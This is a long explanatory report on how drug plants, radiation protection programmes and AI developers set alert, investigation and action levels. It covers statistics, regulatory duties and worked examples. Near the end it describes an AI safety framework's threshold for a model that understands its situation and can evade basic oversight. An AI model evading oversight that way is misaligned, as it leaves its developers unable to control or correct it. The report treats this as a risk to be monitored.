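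A plant can avoid choosing a distribution by setting its level at a percentile of its past counts, such as the value that 95% or 99% of them do not exceed. Gordon and colleagues found that this method predicted later counts well, but with limited data the level was generally just the highest count on record. With 50 plates, the 99th percentile falls between the two highest counts, so one unusual plate can determine it.

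Cleanroom Technology lists a related method, the non-parametric tolerance limit, which shows how much data a limit needs. Suppose a plant uses the highest count so far as its limit and wants 95% confidence that at least 99% of future plates will not exceed it. It needs 299 plates, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. To cover 95% of future plates with the same confidence, it needs 59. Neither method can separate the alert and action limits if the counts themselves show no difference between them. In the steady room above, for example, the 95th and 99th percentiles are both one colony.

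Yang and colleagues proposed a zero-inflated negative binomial model, which treats some plates as certain to be blank, perhaps because nobody worked near them, and applies the negative binomial distribution to the rest. It fitted their data clearly better than the usual methods did. Gordon and colleagues tested how well the models predicted later counts, which is more relevant to a plant setting next year's limits. They found that the negative binomial model predicted well with or without zero inflation, and saw no reason to prefer the zero-inflated version in general. The two findings are compatible because an extra parameter can improve the fit to old data without improving predictions.

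Gordon and colleagues themselves suggested the gamma distribution, which predicted at least as well as either negative binomial for levels at or above the 98th percentile. It describes continuous quantities rather than whole numbers, but it seemed to fit the upper end of the data better, which is the part that determines the limit. It can also be calculated in an ordinary spreadsheet.

When most measurements fall below the smallest amount that the test can quantify, Novick, Zhao and Yang (2017), in *Setting Alert and Action Limits*, treat each of these low results as an unknown value below that amount. They assume that the underlying values follow a log-normal distribution and vary both between testing occasions and within each one. They then use Bayesian statistics to predict new results, and set the limits at high percentiles of that prediction. This method uses the information in the low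 results more carefully, but it requires a statistician and more assumptions than a percentile does.

### Counting contaminated samples instead of colonies

Better statistics cannot make the measurements more precise. USP puts the normal variability of microbial growth tests at half a log10 unit, or a factor of about three in either direction. Results from common air samplers can differ tenfold, and surface sampling generally recovers less than half of the microbes present. USP therefore considers the difference between an alert level of one colony and an action limit of three analytically insignificant, and warns that treating it as real can lead to unwarranted work. *Trending in the Environmental Monitoring Program*, in American Pharmaceutical Review, argues that virtually all of the regulators' cleanroom action limits fall within the noise of the plate count.

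A blank plate is equally hard to interpret, since it means only that the test detected nothing. *Compounding Parenteral Products in Pediatric Wards* compared settle plates from three places where hospital staff prepared injections. The share of blank plates was 97% in a safety cabinet and 71% and 61% in two less protected settings, so one blank plate is weak evidence of where it came from. If plates are independent, however, ten plates from the cabinet would all be blank about 74% of the time, compared with about 3% or less for ten plates from either of the other two places.

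USP's alternative makes use of this. The contamination recovery rate is the share of samples that show any growth, whatever the number of colonies. USP recommends recalculating it every month and suggests these rates as a starting point:

| Area | Share of samples with any growth |
|---|---|
| Isolator or other closed barrier system | Below 0.1% |
| ISO 5, roughly grade A | Below 1% |
| ISO 6 | Below 3% |
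| ISO 7 | Below 5% |
| ISO 8 | Below 10% |

ISO classes rank rooms by the number of particles in the air, and an isolator is a sealed enclosure that operators reach into through built-in gloves. A plant should act if its rate stays above these figures for a significant time or rises above what its own process normally achieves. USP regards an isolated colony in a conventional cleanroom as normal and generally not a reason for correction, because an investigation will almost certainly not find a verifiable cause. The person taking the sample may have introduced the microbe.

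Counting contaminated plates can detect a general rise in contamination better than waiting for a high count. Suppose the steady room's average doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 colonies per plate. If the plant responds to any plate with two or more colonies, it has a 59% chance of noticing the change within 50 plates, but a 21% chance of a false signal in 50 plates when nothing has changed. If it responds instead when eight or more of the 50 plates show any growth, the chance of noticing is 71% and the chance of a false signal is 10%. *Statistical Method for Trending of Excursions in Clean Room Microbiological Monitoring Data* (Gurijala and Barnett, 2021) applies similar thinking to excursions, with rules for recognising an adverse trend that are designed to give few false alarms while the process is in control and a quick signal when it is not.

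The method needs many samples where contamination is very rare. If a plant takes 300 samples a month in a filling area with a true rate of 1%, about three should show growth. If the rate doubles, about six should, but even at 1%, chance alone produces six or more in roughly one month in 12. An isolator needs far more samples. A run of 300 without growth is still just compatible with a true rate of 1%, and it takes about 3,000 to show that the rate is below 0.1%. The plant cannot simply sample more often, because in a conventional cleanroom each sample brings a person close to the open vials. USP warns that too much sampling can be as harmful as too little.

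### Why plants keep numerical limits as well

A recovery rate counts a plate with 200 colonies the same as a plate with one. USP therefore also keeps a colony-count threshold, and asks for a thorough investigation whenever a single ISO 5 sample grows more than 15 colonies. It concedes that there is no real difference between 14 and 15 colonies, or even between 15 and 25. But a count of 200 is so far above the usual zero or one that measurement error cannot explain it.

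Numerical limits also let a plant respond to a single result as soon as someone reads the plate, without waiting for monthly figures. The FDA wants staff to compare each result individually with the alert level and action limit, because an average can hide unacceptable conditions in one place. A plant-wide rate can hide them too. If 10 of 1,000 samples show growth, the rate is only 1%, but all 10 may have come from the same piece of equipment.

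Each method also misses problems that the other detects. Suppose every settle plate in a grade C room grows 20 colonies. Each count is well within the Annex 1 limit of 50, but the recovery rate is 100%. USP suggests a rate below 10% for a room of roughly this class. If instead one plate grows 60 colonies and 999 others grow none, that plate exceeds the Annex 1 limit but barely affects the recovery rate.

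A plant can combine recovery rates with alert and action levels, although R&D World's *Practical Application of Rapid Microbiological Methods* (2014) describes recovery rates as a move away from those levels. The FDA regards a rise in the frequency of contamination as at least as significant as several contaminated samples in a row, and Annex 1 allows alert levels based on trends and repeated events. A plant could therefore keep an action limit for each sample and base its alert level on the share of samples that are contaminated. This would avoid having alert and action levels that differ by only one colony.

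In grade A, any microbial growth exceeds the action limit, so no smaller number of colonies can serve as a warning. Under Annex 1, grade A needs alert levels only for particles. Warnings of microbial contamination have to come from particle counts, from the air pressure that keeps dirtier air out, or from growth in the surrounding grade B room. These substitutes are imperfect. For instance, machinery sheds particles that carry no microbes, so a high particle count may be harmless. An AI developer would have a similar problem if its capability threshold were a model's first complete cyberattack without human help. No smaller number of complete attacks could serve as a warning, so the alert threshold would have to use something that normally comes earlier, such as the number of stages the model completes or the amount of help it needs.

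## Setting levels below a legal limit: radiation doses at work

A drug plant can insist on no growth at all in grade A, but a uranium miner cannot work without receiving some radiation. The law therefore permits a certain dose, and employers set lower levels to keep actual doses well below it. The legal limit is based on an estimate of harm.

### Why employers keep doses below the limit

Large doses of radiation injure tissue directly, for example by clouding the lens of the eye. Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues (2009) write in *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK* that experts don't expect such injuries below about 100 milligrays. For X-rays over the whole body, that equals 100 mSv. The dose limits are low enough to prevent these injuries.

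For cancer, by contrast, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) uses a linear no-threshold model, in which every extra millisievert adds the same small risk, however low the dose. It estimates the risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv). A dose of 20 mSv therefore adds a risk of about 1 in 1,000, and 5 mSv adds about 1 in 4,000. Someone who received 20 mSv every year for 40 years would have an added risk of about 4%.

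Under this model no dose is entirely safe, so a dose limit corresponds to the highest risk regulators will accept. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last revised its limits, in 1991, it aimed to make a radiation worker's risk of dying from a work-related cancer roughly equal to the risk of death in other industries. It kept the annual limit at 50 mSv, although the ICRP was lowering its recommendation to an average of 20 mSv a year.

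Employers must also keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). The NRC's *Operating Philosophy for Maintaining Occupational and Public Radiation Exposures* (2016) names the linear no-threshold model as the basis for ALARA. The word "reasonably" matters because each further reduction tends to cost more than the last. Most workers receive doses far below the limit, so in practice ALARA affects many more of them than the limit does.

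The model is hard to test at low doses. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 mSv, but below that the effect is too small to distinguish from cancers with other causes. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. If 20 mSv adds 0.1 percentage points to that risk, researchers would need to follow about 640,000 exposed people before the extra deaths exceeded two standard deviations of chance variation, even if they knew the normal rate exactly. Two very large ongoing studies of radiation workers have so far supported a linear relationship for some cancers, even at low doses, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

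### The four levels in the IAEA's guide

The IAEA's 2018 safety guide *Occupational Radiation Protection* describes the recording level, investigation level and dose limit introduced earlier, as well as a dose constraint used for planning.

| Level | Who sets it | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording level | Regulator | For example, 1 mSv from a year's intakes | After exposure, to decide which doses go into a worker's record |
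| Investigation level | Usually the employer's management | For example, 5 mSv from a year's intakes | After exposure, to start an investigation |
| Dose constraint | Usually the employer, for a particular source or job | A fraction of the dose limit | Before exposure, to rule out plans with higher predicted doses |
| Dose limit | Law | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any one year | To cap a worker's total occupational dose |

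The IAEA says employers should keep a measurement on file for the worker or the workplace even if it falls below the recording level and nobody converts it into a dose. For radiation from outside the body, the recording level is usually the smallest dose that the dosimeter can detect.

The dose limit is averaged over five years to allow for work such as planned maintenance at a nuclear plant, which can concentrate a worker's dose in one year. A worker can legally receive 45 mSv in the first year, but that leaves 55 mSv for the next four years, or just under 14 mSv a year. The 20 mSv figure also acts as a warning level within the limit. If a worker's dose exceeds 20 mSv in a single year, management should review whether the dose was as low as reasonably achievable, look for ways to restrict later doses and notify the regulator.

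### Investigation levels look back, dose constraints look ahead

Suppose a nuclear plant has to replace a valve in a radioactive area. Planners predict that each worker will receive 8 mSv with ordinary hand tools, 4 mSv behind temporary shielding or 2 mSv with a remote-controlled tool. The plant's dose constraint for the job is 5 mSv, so the planners would normally reject the first option. They then compare the other two and choose the shielding because the remote tool is very expensive.

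After the job, one worker's dosimeter shows 6 mSv. If management set an investigation level of 5 mSv for the job, someone must now find out why the dose was higher than planned. The plant has not broken the law, because a dose constraint is not a legal limit.

The investigation level and the dose constraint happen to be equal here, but the IAEA insists that they be used differently. Investigation levels apply "in a retrospective sense only", and employers should not use dose constraints afterwards to check compliance. Employers may still compare actual doses with the constraint to judge whether their protection strategy worked.

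Without this separation, planners might treat the investigation level as an allowance and accept a plan with a predicted dose of 4.9 mSv, even when improving it slightly would cost almost nothing. Ordinary variation in doses would then push about half the workers over the level. If inspectors treated the constraint as a limit, planners would have an incentive to set it high, and it would no longer rule out poor plans.

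Google DeepMind's alert threshold combines the two uses, because staff set it by the progress they expect and then compare a measured score with it. A developer could separate the two uses by also recording, before training, the score it expects a new model to reach. If the model scored well above that prediction, the developer would have good reason to investigate even if the score was below the alert threshold, because the forecast used to set the safety buffer might be wrong too.

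### Calculating levels for radioactive intakes

Employers estimate the dose from radioactive material inside the body by multiplying the intake, the amount of radioactivity that entered, by a dose coefficient, e. Intake is measured in becquerels (Bq), and one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. Each radioactive substance has its own coefficient, in sieverts per becquerel. For adult workers, the result is the total dose that the material will deliver over the next 50 years, and employers count all of it in the year of the intake.

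The investigation level follows in three steps:

1. Choose the annual dose that should lead to an investigation, here 0.005 Sv (5 mSv).
2. Divide it by N, the number of monitoring periods in a year, to get the share for one period.
3. Divide that share by e to convert it from a dose into an intake.

The result is IL = 0.005/(N × e). The recording level starts from 1 mSv instead of 5, so RL = 0.001/(N × e).

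A hospital that treats patients with iodine-131 might check its staff for it every month. If e is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ Sv/Bq, then N × e = 12 × 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ = 1.32 × 10⁻⁷. (The correct value of e depends on the chemical form of the iodine and on whether the worker inhaled or swallowed it.) The investigation level is 0.005 divided by 1.32 × 10⁻⁷, or about 38,000 Bq a month, and the recording level is about 7,600 Bq.

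Each level is valid only for the monitoring interval used to calculate it. If the hospital checked staff every three months, the investigation level would be about 114,000 Bq. If it later switched to monthly checks without changing the level, a worker could take in nearly 114,000 Bq every month without an investigation. That would add up to almost 15 mSv a year, three times the intended figure.

A worker may also be exposed to more than one source. If someone takes in two radioactive substances, each at 90% of its own investigation level, neither result triggers an investigation, but together they give a dose of 9 mSv a year. The IAEA therefore wants managers to allow for other sources when they set each level.

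### Converting an intake into a body measurement

The hospital has to estimate a worker's intake from measurements made afterward. It can hold a detector near the worker's thyroid gland, where iodine collects, but by then some of the iodine will have decayed or left the body. To interpret the reading, staff need to know m(t), the fraction of the intake still in the thyroid after t days.

A derived investigation level is the reading that corresponds to the investigation level (IL), so staff can compare it directly with the detector's result. It equals IL × m(t₀), where t₀ is the assumed time since the intake. Staff rarely know when the intake happened, so they usually assume the middle of the monitoring period. With N checks a year, this gives t₀ = 365/(2N) days, or about 15 days for monthly checks. If 4% of the iodine remains in the thyroid by then, m(t₀) is 0.04, and the derived investigation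 level is 4% of 38,000, or about 1,500 Bq. The derived recording level is about 300 Bq.

Multiplying the thyroid reading by e would seriously underestimate the dose, because e applies to the whole intake. For a reading of 1,500 Bq, it would give 0.017 mSv instead of the correct estimate of about 0.42 mSv, which is 25 times as high. An AI developer who compares a test score directly with a capability threshold makes a similar mistake, because the score leaves out any ability the testers failed to elicit.

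The assumed date of intake can also cause large errors. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity about every eight days. If a worker inhaled 38,000 Bq at the start of the month, the reading at the end would be about 400 Bq, well below the derived investigation level, and the estimated intake would be too low by a factor of about 3.7. With weekly checks, the same mistake would put the estimate off by a factor of only about 1.4.

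Some derived levels are too low to measure. DOE's *Reference Levels and Derived Reference Levels*, part of a US Department of Energy standard, distinguishes three situations:

- For tritium in urine or caesium-137 in the body, routine tests can detect an amount below the derived investigation level.
- For plutonium, they cannot. The employer has to monitor the workplace closely and order a special test when something there suggests an intake.
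- For the short-lived decay products of radon, no test on the worker is practical. The employer measures the air and records how long each person spends in it.

The standard's investigation level is 1 mSv, stricter than the IAEA's example. The standard also suggests a verification level for unexpected intakes, at which staff take further measurements to find out whether the intake was real. This is the radiation protection level most like a drug plant's alert level, because the first response is only to check.

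### Two warning levels at the University of Michigan

Many University of Michigan staff work with X-ray machines or radioactive materials. The university's *ALARA Program Guideline* (2019) gives two investigation levels, ALARA I and ALARA II, set as percentages of the US annual dose limits.

| Dose to | ALARA I | ALARA II | Annual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 5 mSv (10%) | 15 mSv (30%) | 50 mSv |
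| Lens of the eye | 15 mSv (10%) | 45 mSv (30%) | 150 mSv |
| Skin | 50 mSv (10%) | 150 mSv (30%) | 500 mSv |
| Extremities, such as hands | 250 mSv (50%) | 375 mSv (75%) | 500 mSv |

A worker who reaches ALARA I receives a written notice with advice on reducing the dose, and normally doesn't have to reply. At ALARA II, the radiation safety staff send the same kind of notice and may also investigate. ALARA I works much like an alert level, but ALARA II is weaker than an action limit because the investigation is optional.

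The percentages depend on which limit is used. A whole-body dose of 15 mSv is 30% of the US limit but 75% of the international limit, which averages 20 mSv a year. The guideline does not explain the higher percentages for extremities. People who handle radioactive sources probably receive much larger doses to their hands than to the rest of their bodies, so a 10% level might produce constant notices.

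Michigan applies its levels to the total dose since the start of the year, whereas the IAEA's formula gives each monitoring period its own share. If a worker receives 4 mSv in January and nothing afterwards, the total never reaches ALARA I (5 mSv), but January's dose is nearly ten times a monthly share of 0.42 mSv. A worker whose total reaches 5 mSv must have received at least 0.42 mSv in some month by then, so a monthly level never gives a later warning than the running total. However, it will lead to more investigations of isolated high readings.

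If a person or department repeatedly exceeds ALARA II, the university may set a higher investigation level for them so that it doesn't have to keep investigating a dose that everyone already understands. The radiation policy committee must approve the reasons and record them in its minutes, where the NRC can review them. However, as in a drug plant that recalculates its alert levels, only the fixed legal limit caps how far the levels can rise.

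The guideline also warns against reducing the highest individual doses by exposing more people. Suppose one experienced worker could complete a repair with a dose of 6 mSv. To keep everyone below ALARA I, a manager divides the job among three workers, and each receives 3 mSv because all three need time to reach the equipment and get started. None of them receives a notice, but the total dose rises from 6 to 9 mSv, and under the linear no-threshold model the expected number of cancers caused by the repair also rises by half.

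### Can fixed levels replace ALARA?

In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its regulations and relying on a series of fixed levels below the dose limit. The agency gave expected doses of 1, 5 and 50 mSv a year as an example, according to Nuclear News. An employer might have to provide radiation training at 1 mSv and monitor each worker's dose at 5 mSv. An expected dose of 50 mSv would require a formal extension of the dose limit, under which a worker could receive up to twice the annual limit as long as the five-year average stayed below the annual limit.

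The proposal followed an executive order that directed the agency to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency concluded that science does not currently support a threshold below which radiation poses no cancer risk. Its main complaint is that people applying ALARA have often kept reducing very low doses with no reasonable stopping point. Licensees also generally spend much more to avoid a given dose than the NRC's own benchmark. Fixed levels would make it clear when an employer has done enough.

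The disadvantage is that an employer has less reason to reduce doses that fall between two levels. Suppose 1,000 workers each receive 4.5 mSv a year, and better shielding would cut that to 1.5 mSv. Both doses fall between the agency's first two example levels, so they would trigger the same requirements. However, the linear no-threshold model predicts about nine deaths from 40 years at the higher dose and three from 40 years at the lower. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, McDermott (2026) asks whether doses could rise towards the limits. The NRC is counting on its remaining standards and industry practice to prevent this.

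Two radiation specialists interviewed by Nuclear News had mixed views. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University supported a graded approach, but thought employers should monitor individual doses from 1 mSv a year, not 5. She also objected to extending the annual limit without considering a worker's lifetime dose. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University agreed that people have consistently misinterpreted ALARA. But he called the expected savings of about $9.5 million a year for the industry quite small, and said workers might demand higher pay if their doses rose.

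The Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA in January 2026 without directly replacing it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC accepted comments on its own proposal until the end of August. In July, it expected to finish the new rules within months.

An AI framework with only thresholds has the same weakness as the NRC's proposal, because it gives a developer no reason to reduce the risk from a model just below the lowest threshold. This matters little if the danger appears suddenly at some level of capability. If the danger grows gradually, as the linear no-threshold model assumes for radiation, a developer also needs a general duty to reduce risk where the cost is reasonable.

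### The separate history of "action level"

A drug plant sets action limits for a process it runs, but in radiation protection "action level" began as a term for unplanned exposure. ICRP's *国際放射線防護委員会勧告*, the Japanese edition of recommendations adopted in September 1965, lists it among new terms. *The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)* explains that "dose limit" was the term for planned or controlled exposure. National authorities were to set action levels for uncontrolled sources, and would generally intervene only if doing so caused less harm than the radiation.

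Radon, a natural radioactive gas that can build up inside buildings, is a typical case. An employer who plans to use an X-ray machine can keep doses low from the start, or decide not to use it. Radon is already in the house, so the owner has to decide whether removing it is worth the expense and disruption. An action level is therefore the point at which intervention becomes worthwhile, and it need not be a fraction of any dose limit.

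The ICRP's 1990 recommendations kept this distinction, calling activities that add radiation "practices" and efforts to reduce existing exposure "interventions". As Cooper and colleagues explain, the 2007 recommendations replaced these categories with planned, existing and emergency exposure situations. Dose constraints apply to planned situations, and reference levels apply to existing situations, such as radon, and to emergencies. Constraints and reference levels both separate acceptable protection plans from unacceptable ones. "Reference level" is easy to misread because the DOE standard uses it for any value that triggers a specified action, including an investigation level.

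The 2007 change matters most in emergencies. Planners used to look mainly at how much of the dose an intervention would prevent, but now they also have to consider how much would remain. Suppose that after an accident, sheltering indoors would reduce people's dose from 100 mSv to 40 mSv in one town and from 30 mSv to 15 mSv in another. Sheltering prevents four times as much radiation in the first town, but if the reference level is 20 mSv, it is sufficient only in the second. A developer can judge safeguards the same way. A filter that blocks 90% of dangerous requests to a very capable model may leave more risk than one that blocks half of those to a much weaker model.

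## Deciding what each level requires people to do

After an excursion, staff confirm the reading, contain the problem, investigate its cause, decide what to do about the affected batch or worker, correct the cause, check that the correction worked and close the case. If the reading exceeded only the lower level, they often stop after the first step or two.

Drug plants have the most explicit rules. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, publishes its own edition of Annex 1. WHO (2022) revised its guide to sterile medicines jointly with PIC/S and the European Union, so the three now use a harmonised text. The table compares the duties in Annex 1 with those in ISO's control chart standard, the DOE dosimetry standard and the University of Michigan's *ALARA Program* (2019).

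| Where | Duty at the lower level | Duty at the higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Control charts | Warning limit: none, though staff may take another sample at once | Control limit: look for an assignable cause, perhaps stopping or adjusting the process |
| Cleanrooms | Alert level: assess the result, follow it up and consider an investigation or correction | Action limit: investigate the root cause, assess the effect on products, correct and prevent |
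| Water for making drugs | Alert level: record the result and find out whether it is isolated or part of a trend | Action limit: investigate the probable causes and the effect on products |
| DOE dosimetry | Verification level: find out whether the intake is real | Investigation level: establish what happened and under what conditions |
| University of Michigan | ALARA I: send a written notice | ALARA II: send a written notice and perhaps investigate |

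Annex 1 gives cleanroom staff some discretion at the alert level, but they have to consider whether an investigation or a correction would keep conditions in the room from getting worse.

At Michigan, a copy of the ALARA I notice also goes to the worker's supervisor. The notice may arrive late, because the radiation safety staff only have to review doses once a quarter. Someone who passes 5 mSv in early January could work almost until April before hearing about it.

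### Confirming the reading

The DOE standard separates this step from the investigation by giving it its own level, the verification level. Below that level, staff accept the routine result and calculate the dose from default assumptions.

Some readings need no further response. NIST's *Remedial actions*, a page from an American government handbook, lists three causes of a signal for which staff should discard the measurement and leave the process alone: chance, a glitch in setting up or operating the measurement, and a recording error. Staff need evidence of a glitch, however, or they could dismiss any unwelcome reading as one. Under Annex 1, an occasional large-particle count from a particle counter in grade A may be false, caused by stray light or electronic noise, but consecutive or regular counts call for an investigation even if they are low.

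A measurement cannot always be repeated. Suppose that on a Tuesday the track that feeds stoppers to a filling machine jams, and an operator reaches into grade A to free it. Afterwards the operator presses the fingers of both gloves onto plates of growth medium. The following Monday a technician finds two colonies on one of the plates. The action limit in grade A is no growth, so the result exceeds it.

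A hospital could measure a worker's thyroid again the next day, but these gloves were thrown away six days ago and can't be tested again. The laboratory can only check for its own mistakes. A second technician confirms the count, the label matches the sampling record, and an unused plate from the same lot has grown nothing. With no evidence of an error, the plant treats the result as real.

### Containing the problem before anyone knows the cause

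Colonies take days to grow on the sampling plates, so Annex 1 requires some containment at the time of sampling. An operator who samples gloves after a critical intervention must put on new outer gloves before continuing. The contaminated glove therefore left the filling line six days before anyone knew it was contaminated.

The plant fills one batch of vials every working day, so by Monday afternoon it has made Tuesday's batch and four more. PIC/S requires a plant assessing the effect of an excursion to include batches made between the sampling and the report. The quality manager puts all five batches on hold and keeps the operator out of grade A for the time being. If an AI developer's staff had already built newer versions from a model by the time its test results came in, the developer would have to hold back those versions too.

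When results arrive immediately, staff can contain the problem much sooner. Particle counters run continuously in grade A areas during critical work and must set off an alarm if the count exceeds the alert level. The plant's procedures must define the response, including whether to take extra microbial samples.

### Investigating the cause

Control charting has a useful tool for this step, the out-of-control action plan. It is a list of causes that staff have found before, arranged by the kind of signal each one produces. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* builds one from the coil factory's investigations. Besides the wrong die and the overheated oven, staff had traced an unusually wide spread within one group of coils to poor material from a new supplier. The resulting plan has two branches:

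- If the spread within a group is too wide, check that the supplier has documented its ability to meet the specification. If it has not, switch suppliers.
- If a group's average is too high or too low, check the die and replace it if it is the wrong one. Then check the oven temperature and correct it for the next run.

An operator can work through such a list in minutes, but it contains only causes that somebody has already found. To find new ones, ASTM (2021) suggests flow charts, brainstorming, cause-and-effect diagrams and Pareto analysis, which ranks causes by how much of the problem each accounts for. The textbook also warns against testing one suspect at a time when several things have changed together. Suppose coils are defective only when thin wire passes through a hot oven. Someone who tests thin wire at the normal temperature, and then normal wire in a hot oven, will find no defects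 in either test.

For radiation, the IAEA lists what every investigation should cover:

- the circumstances that led to the suspected exposure;
- whether the dose measurements are correct;
- how likely doses are to exceed limits under current working conditions;
- what corrective action to take.

An investigation can also change the estimated dose. Under the DOE standard, investigators should replace default assumptions with actual conditions as far as is reasonable. In the hospital example, a thyroid reading of 1,500 Bq gave a dose of about 0.42 mSv on the assumption that the worker took in the iodine in the middle of the month. If the worker remembers a spill on the first day, the estimate rises to about 1.5 mSv.

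The drug plant's investigators first identify the colonies as a common skin bacterium. They then check the operator's earlier samples. Two of the last ten plates taken from the operator's gloves when leaving grade B had grown one colony each. Both were well within that room's limit of five, but only about one in 100 of the other operators' plates had grown anything. A video of Tuesday's intervention shows the operator leaning on a door frame with one hand and then pushing the stopper track with the same glove without disinfecting it.

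### Deciding about the batch

Exceeding an action limit requires an investigation but does not determine what happens to the product. Annex 1 requires plants to use monitoring results when they decide whether to release a batch. It also cautions that no single monitoring method is reliable enough to show that the process was free of microbes. Tuesday's air samples and settle plates were all blank, for example, but they could not have detected bacteria that went directly from a glove to the stopper track.

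Testing the finished vials would not help much either. Suppose the bacteria reached 60 of the 20,000 vials in the batch. A random sample of 20 vials would have only about a 6% chance of including a contaminated one.

Every stopper used after the jam slid along the track that the glove had touched, and the plant can no longer tell which vials it filled before the jam. The quality manager therefore rejects all of Tuesday's batch. Staff sterilised the track that night, and the operator did not reach into grade A again, so the other four batches stay on hold only until their own plates finish incubating. Those plates show no growth, so the manager releases all four.

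The decision on Tuesday's batch might have been different if the operator had freed the track with sterile forceps and staff had thrown away the open vials nearby. The plate would still have grown two colonies, and the plant would still have had to investigate.

### Deciding about the worker

Unlike a batch, a dose cannot be discarded, so the employer's decision concerns the worker's future exposure. Suppose a worker receives 32 mSv in the first year of a five-year period because a repair took longer than planned. Because this is above 20 mSv, management takes the three steps the IAEA asks for. It reviews whether better preparation would have reduced the dose, limits the worker to an average of 17 mSv a year for the next four years, and reports the dose and the circumstances to the regulator.

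If a worker receives more than 50 mSv in a year, the employer must report it to the regulator immediately and should have a system for informing the workers involved. The worker may still continue to work with radiation if the regulator sees no health reason against it. The employer and the regulator have to agree on a temporary dose restriction, in consultation with the worker and, where appropriate, an occupational physician. A worker who has received 60 mSv in the first year has 40 mSv left for the other four years, or 10 mSv a year if the employer spreads it evenly.

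The IAEA asks for the same treatment when someone has unintentionally come close to a limit, and it wants regulators to ensure that these workers keep their right to work. This also protects the measurements, because if people could lose their jobs over a high reading, some would have a reason to leave their dosimeters in a locker.

### Correcting the cause and checking the correction

After its investigation, the drug plant had two things to correct, the operator's technique and the track that jammed. Annex 1 requires plants to have a system for removing people from cleanroom work on grounds including an adverse trend in their samples. The operator must retrain and requalify before returning to aseptic work, and the plant should consider including a successful media fill in the requalification.

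Retraining one person does not prevent the next jam. For radiation protection, the IAEA ranks engineered controls such as shielding first, administrative controls such as rules second, and protective equipment last. By that ranking, a redesigned track that rarely jams is better than a reminder to disinfect gloves, because fewer people will need to reach into grade A. After its bad batch of material, the coil factory's management introduced an administrative control by requiring new suppliers to document that their processes could meet its standards.

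The plant then has to find out whether the correction worked. Radiation protection has a separate category, confirmatory monitoring, for checking assumptions, such as the assumption that a protective measure is effective. For cleanrooms, Annex 1 suggests sampling extra locations after an incident to verify that cleaning or another correction has worked.

A few good results may not be enough to show that retraining worked. Before retraining, about one in five plates taken as the operator left grade B grew a colony. If nothing had changed, ten plates in a row without growth would still occur about 11% of the time. It takes 14 in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

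Annex 1 has a rule for checks that take different lengths of time. After a plant disinfects its water system with chemicals, it must approve the chemical test results before using the water again. The microbial tests are slower, so production may resume before they finish, but the plant cannot consider releasing any batch made with the water until it has approved those results too. After strengthening a safeguard, an AI developer could similarly require quick tests before internal work resumes and slower ones before release.

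### Closing the case

Some investigations find no cause, and ISO accepts that staff may then have to attribute the signal to chance. That explanation is reasonable for one excursion but becomes harder to believe as similar ones accumulate.

Records of closed cases need to be easy to compare. PIC/S counts isolated excursions as a trend if they keep occurring in similar circumstances, such as a single excursion after each planned maintenance. Each investigation might reasonably end without finding a cause, and the pattern would appear only when somebody compared the dates with the maintenance log. Plants must also watch for changes in the kinds of microbes they find, especially moulds and spore-forming bacteria, which are difficult to control.

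If staff find a cause, they can add it to the action plan. Then, the next time a glove plate grows colonies after a jam, investigators can start by reviewing the video.

### Features the practices share

In each practice, the response at the lower level takes little work. Staff measure another vial, repeat a urine test or send a letter. The response needs to be quick because lower levels produce many alerts. The steady cleanroom described earlier, where the plant read 200 plates a week, produced about 19 alerts a week by chance. Responding to them would take about five hours a week at 15 minutes each, but 38 working days a week if each required a two-day investigation.

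People write down the response to each level before a reading reaches it. In radiation protection, the employer draws up local rules in consultation with the workers. The rules state any investigation level and what to do if a result exceeds it, and they should be on display or easy to find in the workplace. Annex 1 requires written procedures for both of its levels, and a control chart has an action plan. Someone who chose the response after seeing the result would already know how burdensome it would be, which could influence the choice.

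Each level also needs a particular person to act on it. The IAEA tells management to identify in advance who will start an investigation, and to define the purpose of each investigation level and the actions that go with it. The licence holder must document the names and responsibilities of the people it designates. Its experts should report directly to the senior person responsible for safety at the site, so a bad result does not have to pass through the managers whose work it might interrupt.

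These systems also give somebody the authority to stop work. A machine operator may shut down the line, and a drug plant can bar a person from the cleanroom. The University of Michigan's radiation safety officer can immediately halt any activity that appears to threaten health and safety or violate the university's licence or the regulations. The officer does not have to wait for a dose to reach ALARA II or for the radiation policy committee's next quarterly meeting. The committee can overrule the officer, but it must record its reasons in the minutes.

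## The warning levels in current AI safety frameworks

The AI developers' equivalent of these written procedures is the safety framework, a published document that defines capability thresholds and states what the company will do when a model reaches one. Companies write their own frameworks, but the frameworks have also become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all plan stronger safeguards at some upper level, but they differ considerably in what they have below it.

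### Google DeepMind's two kinds of lower level

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. They cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, manipulation of people, and AI research. Each level is the smallest set of abilities that would make severe harm possible.

The alert threshold warns that a model may soon reach a critical level. Staff can base it on a test score, expert judgement or other information.

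The company added tracked capability levels, which mark smaller but present dangers, in April 2026. There are two so far:

- For weapons, the model gives people with low or medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm. The critical level concerns the same people, but severe harm.
- For human control, the model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out its significantly undermining control.

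An alert threshold can be above or below a tracked level. Suppose, as before, that a critical level corresponds to a score of 75 on some test and a tracked level to a score of 60.

- If scores rise by 10 points between assessments, the alert threshold is 65. A model that scores 62 has passed the tracked level but not the alert threshold. The company needs safeguards against the smaller harm now, but has no particular reason to expect severe harm before its next assessment.
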